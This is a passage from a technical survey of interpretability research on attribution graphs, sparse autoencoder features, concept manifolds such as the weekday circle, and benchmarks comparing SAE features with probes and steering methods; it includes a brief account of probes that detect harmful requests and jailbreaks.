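The completeness and replacement scores measure how much of an attribution graph is explained. Completeness is the share of each node's inputs that come from explained sources, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives versions of both scores for groups of features.

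The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three links, and at each link 20% of the input comes from an error. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. One of Anthropic's example graphs had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output was not traced to the prompt. For the same prompt, transcoders that each covered only one layer had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of 0.37. Such graphs tend to have longer chains, so errors can enter at more points. Both scores use the absolute size of each contribution, so they measure influence in either direction, not a share of the final logit.

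### How a partial circuit comes to look complete

A full graph can have millions of links, so researchers prune it. They rank the nodes by influence, keep the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, and then do the same for the links. The table shows the effect of pruning on one of Anthropic's graphs, for a prompt that ends partway through an acronym. Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

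| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph is the easiest to read but the least complete. If a diagram also hides the error nodes, it shows only labelled boxes and arrows leading towards the answer, and the reader can't see that some influence is missing. Published diagrams simplify further by manually merging similar features and leaving out those with obvious roles. *Circuit Tracing* deliberately does not measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain.

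Some gaps do not appear as error nodes. In the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model's answer "B" traced back to a feature active on that option. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Completeness does not measure this omission. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss cases where the important step was one feature preventing another from firing.

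The errors can also change when someone edits a feature, so treating them as fixed is risky. Suppose an activation is (1.00, 0.99), and a TopK SAE has one feature for each axis but can use only one at a time. The reconstruction is (1.00, 0) and the error is (0, 0.99). If an edit lowers the first entry by 0.02, the SAE switches to the other feature, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 0.99) and the error becomes (0.98, 0). The edited activation is (0.98, 0.99), but adding the old error to the new reconstruction gives (0, 1.98).

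Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that such switches are common. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs keep the original set. In one pair, their predictions of the change in feature values had a median error of 74% of the true change, and reselecting the active features reduced this to 12%. But when Li put the predicted values back into the model, the improved ones predicted the effect on verb agreement less accurately than the original ones. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation than occurred in the model.

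### When the remainder is harmless

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares its tools to a microscope, which can show only some things but is worth judging by the discoveries it makes possible. The paper reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

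In one of these successes, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer could have stayed "Austin", so the change is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. The unexplained part of the graph doesn't weaken that conclusion, because the claim is only that this step exists and affects the answer.

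The usual defence of feature-level explanations is that every scientific model leaves something out. A physicist can ignore air resistance when predicting the fall of a heavy stone because a calculation shows that it hardly changes the result. An SAE's error is similarly harmless if it has little effect on the behaviour in question on all the inputs the explanation is meant to cover. A large error can also be harmless if the claim concerns one step and an intervention confirms that step.

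The defence fails when someone claims that the explanation is complete, applies it to unfamiliar inputs, or concludes from a missing feature that the model has not represented a concept. In one test, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as one to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues therefore caution that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their methods would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

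## Concepts arranged on curves and surfaces

A dictionary rebuilds each activation from single directions, which suits concepts that are either absent or present at some strength. But weekdays, temperatures and colours have values that follow an order or a cycle. A model may arrange these values along a curve or surface (a manifold), and several features may then each describe a different part of one concept.

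### Why one direction may not be enough

Suppose a model stored the weekdays along a single direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart, although they are neighbours. Arranging the days on a circle keeps each one next to its neighbours, but it takes two dimensions.

Values that don't wrap around can need extra dimensions too. On a straight line, a ReLU neuron can fire for all values above 17 or all values below 17, but not only for values close to 17. If the line bends into an arc, a neuron can fire only for values close to 17. A model could also give each of 150 values its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions.

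In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) treat several dimensions as one concept only if no rotation splits them into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that are never active together, as directions for different dog breeds might be. A circle meets this condition because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

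### Finding the weekday circle

An SAE could describe a circle with very few features, but two of them would usually have to be active at once. Engels and colleagues reasoned that the sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE should learn many features in the same plane, with similar directions. They grouped features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted these reconstructions along their principal components.

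In GPT-2, the clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the right order. The researchers scored 1,000 clusters on how hard they were to split into simpler parts, and these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and they did not know whether such concepts are rare or their method missed them.

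To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then fitted a circle to the activations at the weekday's token. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average across the prompts. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a Thursday prompt. The plane therefore contained nearly all the information about the day that the model needed for this task.

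The plane they had found from SAE features also worked. Editing it in layer 8 of Mistral put the new answer's logit above the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane they had fitted directly. When they edited layer 6 with each plane instead, the SAE plane still put the new answer ahead by 2.32, while the directly fitted plane left the two answers about level. Intervening on a group of features can thus work well even if no single feature represents the whole concept.

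### Whole curves and local pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the usual sum of directions to a sum of points on manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds present in x

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, such as Tuesday on the weekday circle, and fᵢ maps that point to activation space. If every manifold is a ray starting at zero, the model reduces to ordinary concept directions.

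An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it. The group may have no more features than the number of dimensions the manifold spans in activation space, which is two for a circle. An SAE tiles the manifold if different features cover different regions.

For example, two signed coordinates can specify any point on a circle of radius 1. SAE features can't be negative, so a dictionary can use four features instead, pointing right, left, up and down. It could also use eight features spaced 45 degrees apart, with only the nearest one or two active at each point.

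| | Four features along the axes | Eight features, nearest two active | Eight features, nearest one active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the circle where each feature is active | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Active features at a typical point | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average sum of feature values | 1.27 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Explained variance | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The eight local features have a lower L1 penalty than the four along the axes. If only one is active at a time, they also halve L0 and lose just 5% of the variance. Training therefore favors cutting the circle into arcs when the SAE has room for more features.

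Changing one local feature moves the activation off the circle. Suppose the activation is at the top, (0, 1), and the target is the right-hand point, (1, 0). Adding the right-pointing feature at strength 1 gives (1, 1), which is only halfway to the target in angle and 1.41 from the centre. Adding it at strength 3 gives (3, 1), which is closer to the right angle but more than three times as far from the centre as the circle is. If the activation starts on the left, at (−1, 0), adding the feature at strength 1 moves it to the centre, where it has no direction. The effect of steering with one feature therefore depends on where the activation starts, which may be one reason that features have different effects in different contexts.

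Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition under which a sparse code captures a manifold. Suppose the manifold lies in a k-dimensional space and the dictionary contains k features that span exactly that space. Suppose also that k meets Donoho and Elad's uniqueness condition, which one can rewrite in terms of the largest overlap μ as

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, an idealised search for the sparse code captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

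The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that training has already found the right features. For a circle, μ must also be below 1/3, which excludes all the dictionaries in the table. Neighbouring local features overlap by 0.71, and opposite features along an axis overlap by 1 in absolute value. The proof covers an idealised code whose values can be negative, so it doesn't show that an ordinary SAE will capture a circle.

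### Manifolds in synthetic and real activations

To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built 128-dimensional activations from 48 known objects. These included circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, each at a random orientation. Every activation was the sum of points on four of the objects. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. For each object, they then chose a few features and measured how well those features reconstructed the object's contribution to the activations.

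The SAE captured the objects best with about four active features. With fewer, it scattered each object across features it also used for unrelated objects. With many more, several redundant features covered the same region, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Even the best setting can't have been perfect, because four objects together usually need about ten coordinates. In one respect, the test is easier than with a real model, because the 48 objects span at most 126 dimensions in total and so could all fit into the space without overlapping.

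The group then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year. Using more features kept improving the reconstruction of a concept, well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Some of this is because feature values can't be negative, which means a circle needs at least three features, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Many features covered only part of a concept's range, and their ranges overlapped. In most SAEs, some year features fired once every ten years and others fired according to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that real SAEs mix features that span a whole manifold with features that tile it.

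Someone who reads these features one at a time could miss the concept entirely. To find groups of features without labels, the researchers estimated whether each feature made each other feature more or less likely to be active, after accounting for the rest. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Similarity between decoder directions failed to separate three known concepts in a comparison using nine of their features. Engels and colleagues had used that similarity to find the weekday circle, so it works in some cases, but tiling features far apart on a curve can point in quite different directions.

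Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that many of the negative results on SAEs reflect curved concepts rather than a failure of the SAEs. They have some evidence that individual features matched poorly across SAEs even though the SAEs agreed closely on the overall shape of each manifold. Part of the instability across seeds may therefore come from SAEs dividing the same curve differently. But curvature can't explain all the failures. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, three of the four SAE designs missed nearly all the true features, even though each feature was a single direction.

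### Counting characters in a line

Tiling does not always make a concept hard to find. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To break lines correctly, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, work out the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

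In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that tracked the number of characters so far. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. The ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near their own directions.

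The model uses the part of the activation in these six dimensions. Removing it from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. In a line with 42 characters so far, replacing it with the average for other character counts was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

To calculate how many characters remain on the line, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset. Each head responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads together give a precise estimate. The model represents the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next word, w, in nearly perpendicular spaces. The word fits when r − w is at least zero, so a straight boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those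 that don't.

Describing the same calculation with features takes many separate pieces and links, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But the features led them to the curves. They had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. A linear probe could predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, but that score would not have revealed that the counts lie on a curve.

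Automatic labels may not reveal this either. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in open models, each active over a limited range of positions. It finds that the automatic labels for these features often don't describe their role in counting.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

The averages for 150 character counts trace most of their curve, but the seven weekdays give only seven points, so drawing a ring through them requires an assumption about what lies between. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the positions between weekdays are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They concluded that the circle may represent time continuously.

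In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the activation around it at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, so moving steadily around the ring changed the output in seven steps.

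Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a small change at layer 2 altered the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each weekday. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. Gupta and colleagues take the minima as a sign that the model has seven separate states, because earlier studies found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity.

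The strength of this pattern depends on the model and on which directions of change are measured. Sensitivity to changes along the ring was 3.7 times as high between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Part of the effect comes from the logits of the weekday names, but a weaker pattern with seven peaks remained after the researchers excluded those names from the output. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies ordinary activations.

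Their other tests don't rely on that assumption. They looked for what the space between two days might represent, beginning with the time of day. In prompts such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, later times moved the activation towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

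These small shifts also seem to have almost no effect on the time of day the model predicts. The group used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the early-to-late direction, which lies outside the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

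The space between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved straight towards the centre from one day's position rather than along the arc between the days, and their distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27%. The result is clearest for days two or three apart, because the clusters for neighbouring days were too close to separate well.

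Finally, the group checked 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. At first, the activations for each day appeared widely scattered and partly filled the gaps between days. But a context might shift all seven days together. To remove this shift, the researchers put each weekday at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. Different contexts had shifted the whole arrangement without rotating it.

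Together, these results are strong evidence against a continuous weekday ring in Llama, but they don't rule out a circular arrangement, since the seven days still share a plane and appear in calendar order. The date experiments by Engels and colleagues don't depend on what lies between the days, because they moved activations to the positions of actual days. The objection may not apply to character counts, colours or temperatures. Weekdays are a discrete concept, which makes separate states more likely, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts for future work.

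### Smooth steering near the output

Evidence from the same model had seemed to support a continuous ring. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of ring at layer 28, using questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They then moved activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability passed smoothly through the days in between when they followed the curve, but jumped between days that were not neighbours when they took the straight line.

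A straight path produces less natural outputs because it cuts through the inside of the circle. If the days are evenly spaced, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the line between them is 0.22 radii from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs along each path strayed from the model's natural outputs. The total was 0.34 for curved paths between weekdays and 0.93 for straight ones, and they found that curved paths had similar advantages for months, letters and ages. When they searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, the resulting path was also closer to the curve than a straight path was.

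Gupta and colleagues argue that the smoothness comes from steering close to the output, where changes in the activation translate almost directly into changes in the logits. When they steered at the weekday's token in layer 2 on the same questions, the seven steps returned. The two results are compatible because the steered activations represent different things. At layer 28, the activation from which the model predicts its answer can represent any split of probability between Monday and Tuesday, so intermediate points are meaningful. The weekday's token at layer 2 mainly has to represent which day the prompt named. Smooth steering at the end of the network is useful for controlling the answer, but it is weak evidence that earlier layers represent the day as a continuous quantity.

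### Circles that the model does not compute with

A clear shape in a plot shows that the activations contain information in an orderly form, but not that the model uses that shape to compute. GPT-2's activations for the weekdays form a circle, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, about as many as guessing would get. Gupta and colleagues note that circular arrangements can arise from correlations in the training text alone.

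A model may answer well without rotating around the circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February. Rotating halfway around the circle from August would give the same answer.

They showed this by copying parts of activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Different questions whose answer was March could give either 3 or 15, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. The model had also computed the right sum for many of the month questions it answered incorrectly.

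The addition takes place in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. The circles in layer 18 represent the sum with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than 7 weekdays or 12 months. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, perform most of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%.

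These findings come from one model and cover only questions that add to a date. They are compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answer by moving the activation to another point on the circle. The circle can supply the day or month named in the prompt even if a different mechanism does the addition. A plot of the month circle would not have revealed that mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found it by testing which swaps changed the answer, and only then examined the geometry at that point in the network.

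## Comparisons with dense vectors and supervised methods

Feucht and colleagues swapped parts of Llama's activations to work out how it adds months, without using a sparse dictionary. Researchers who already know which concept they want, and have labelled examples of it, can often do without one too. If simpler methods that use those examples detect or control the concept better than an SAE feature does, researchers have little practical reason to train an SAE for that purpose.

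### Finding a direction with labels

Suppose a researcher has activations from texts that contain a concept and from texts that don't. There are three common ways to get a direction from them:

- A difference-of-means vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.
- A linear probe supplies its weights w, and its reading of the concept is w · x.
- A learned subspace comes from a search by gradient descent for one or more directions along which an edit changes the model's output as intended.

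All three are dense, meaning they can use every dimension of the activation and don't have to be sums of a few dictionary entries. They also need new labels for every concept, whereas an SAE is trained once, without labels.

A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for steering. Suppose activations have the form c(1, 0) + n(1, 1), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise that averages zero. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is what the concept adds to the activation. The best probe is (1, −1), because its dot product with the activation cancels the noise and equals c. But steering with (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect.

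A fair comparison gives every method the same labels, test data and tuning effort. If a probe is trained on labelled examples while the SAE feature is chosen by its automatic description, the result depends on the description as much as on the feature. Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data is the opposite mistake, because it favours the SAEs.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. For each concept, a language model helped write 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond only to the word.

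The detection score is the AUC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers used half the instructions to choose a steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

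| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

The SAE feature whose label matched the concept ranked ninth of 12 methods at detection and seventh of 12 at steering. It steered better than the linear probe, and the difference of means beat it on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting and fine-tuning steered far better than all three.

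The SAE did worse at detection mostly because of its labels. Using the training examples to choose another feature from the same dictionary closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the difference of means. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAE's poor performance to the automatic labels. But better detection did not improve steering. The detection test is also easy to pass without understanding the model, since simply counting the words in the text scored 0.914.

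### Probing under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that ought to favour SAEs, such as few or noisy labels. In those conditions, a probe trained on a handful of meaningful features might be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one trained on thousands of raw numbers. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

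They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, would improve results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the SAE probe on 14 tasks, but including it slightly lowered the average test score. Including it also didn't meaningfully improve scores when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal. They also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression after flipping up to half the training labels, and the SAE probe did no better on average.

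SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Removing features that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the lost performance on this task.

An apparent advantage for SAEs also shrank when the baseline improved. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared when the researchers tried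 hard to find a strong baseline.

One result did favour the SAE. A single feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also flag suspicious sentences, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

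### Detecting harmful intent

A Google DeepMind team reported similar results in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on new datasets that included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of words in a harmful text.

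A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Single SAE features could not fit the training set well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error, so choosing features better could not recover it. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored less than 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data.

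The SAE had little room to outperform the dense probe in this comparison, because the dense probe was already almost perfect. The dense probe had also benefited from the SAE. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless training data contained questions. They removed this and similar cues before training the final probes. They still concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and lowered the priority of fundamental research on them, partly because other groups had found similar weaknesses.

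### Choosing features by their output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench's steering experiments used the wrong kind of feature. Input features mainly detect patterns in the text, while output features mainly promote particular words. To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list.

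For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is approximately

p(1 − r/V)

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in early layers, and high output scores in late ones. For example, a feature in layer 8 of one Gemma model fired on words such as "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was near zero. Turning it up had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and could make the model mention hair in a coherent sentence.

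Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out features with low output scores. The other rows come from the original benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
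| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, the filtered SAE beat every other method that edits activations with a single direction, and at layer 20 it came close to the best of them. But about three-quarters of the improvement at layer 31 was present before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. The filter also drops a concept whenever it drops the concept's feature, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the other methods' scores. The filter identifies in advance which features will steer well, but it doesn't supply better features for the concepts it drops.

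Gradient-based methods for selecting features suggest that activity alone is a poor guide to steering, and other evidence supports this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal, and that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well.

### AxBench in 2026

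Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched tags to features in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches in each run. They chose the steering strength separately for each match. For several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (an average of about 0.6 on this model), though prompting was still better.

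Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because concepts such as "baseball" are easier to work into an answer. The LoRA scores come from the original, harder concepts, so the near-tie is not a fair comparison. But on the same labels, the features scored almost as high as prompting on the rating for including the concept. This is better evidence that the selected features had the effects their labels implied, though only for the best matches. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so in this setting good labels seem to have mattered more than the distinction between input and output features.

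Sparse features can also help when a method combines many of them. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to test steering towards six levels of cognitive complexity, from remembering to creating. Optimising sparse features beat a dense version of the method on five of the six levels, with scores of 0.950 against 0.907 for "understand" and a smaller gap, 1.399 against 1.389, for "evaluate". These scores can't be compared with AxBench's original ones because the concepts are different.

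### Discovering concepts without labels

All the benchmarks so far use concepts chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that no one has specified. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline. A probe can test whether surprise matters, but someone has to think of surprise first. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks.

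An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation, and usually contains less, so there is reason to expect SAEs to do worse at detection. They could still have an advantage when labels are scarce, because a better arrangement of the same information could make learning easier, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case and found no advantage on average.

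Dense methods can sometimes also discover unexpected concepts. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE feature for punctuation showed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw in the dataset by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. They note that such a classifier gives only one broad pattern, while an SAE can separate several. But the model may not use a feature that helps explain a dataset, so these discoveries are more direct evidence about the text than about the model.

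### Removing a cue without separating labels

*Sparse Feature Circuits* tests a case in which the labels do not distinguish the wanted concept, profession, from an unwanted one, gender. The task is to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A dense vector fitted to these labels therefore cannot separate the two concepts.

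The method, called SHIFT, finds the features that most affect the classifier. A person inspects them and deletes those that seem irrelevant to the profession. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where random guessing is 50% accurate. A good classifier should predict profession accurately but gender only at chance.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
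| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the same biased data, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Deleting neurons instead gave only 75.5% accuracy on profession, even though *Sparse Feature Circuits* used the missing gender labels to choose those neurons. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later improved profession accuracy by another 1.7% with SAEs specialised for the subject.

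This is one of the clearest practical successes for sparse features, because a person's judgement could replace the missing labels. But gender is an easy cue to recognise, and anyone who already suspected it could build a gender vector from other texts and remove that vector. The comparison did not include this option. SHIFT has a stronger advantage when nobody knows what the unwanted cue is.

### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

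Comparing an SAE with a single vector doesn't show how well a whole dictionary separates several concepts. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary from labels and used it as a standard for SAEs. They chose a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary".

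Earlier work had found that the model represents which name appears once, which name appears twice, and their order. For each possible value, such as "the name that appears once is Mary", Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change Mary to Alice, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Alice's. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as when they inserted the activation from a real prompt about Alice.

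They allowed the same number of changes for the SAEs, removing one feature and adding another. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by overwriting everything at once.

Standard ReLU SAEs trained on this task reconstructed the activations well but were much worse at edits than the supervised dictionary. TopK and gated SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task. Freezing the decoder directions at random values made the edits significantly worse, unlike in some of the comparisons with random dictionaries, so the learned directions mattered here.

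The conditions favored the successful SAEs, which were trained only on sentences of this kind. The TopK SAEs also used three active features, matching the number of known properties. The results show that an SAE can separate concepts about as well as supervised methods can. They don't show that a general-purpose SAE will find those concepts among everything else a model represents.

### When a dense direction misleads

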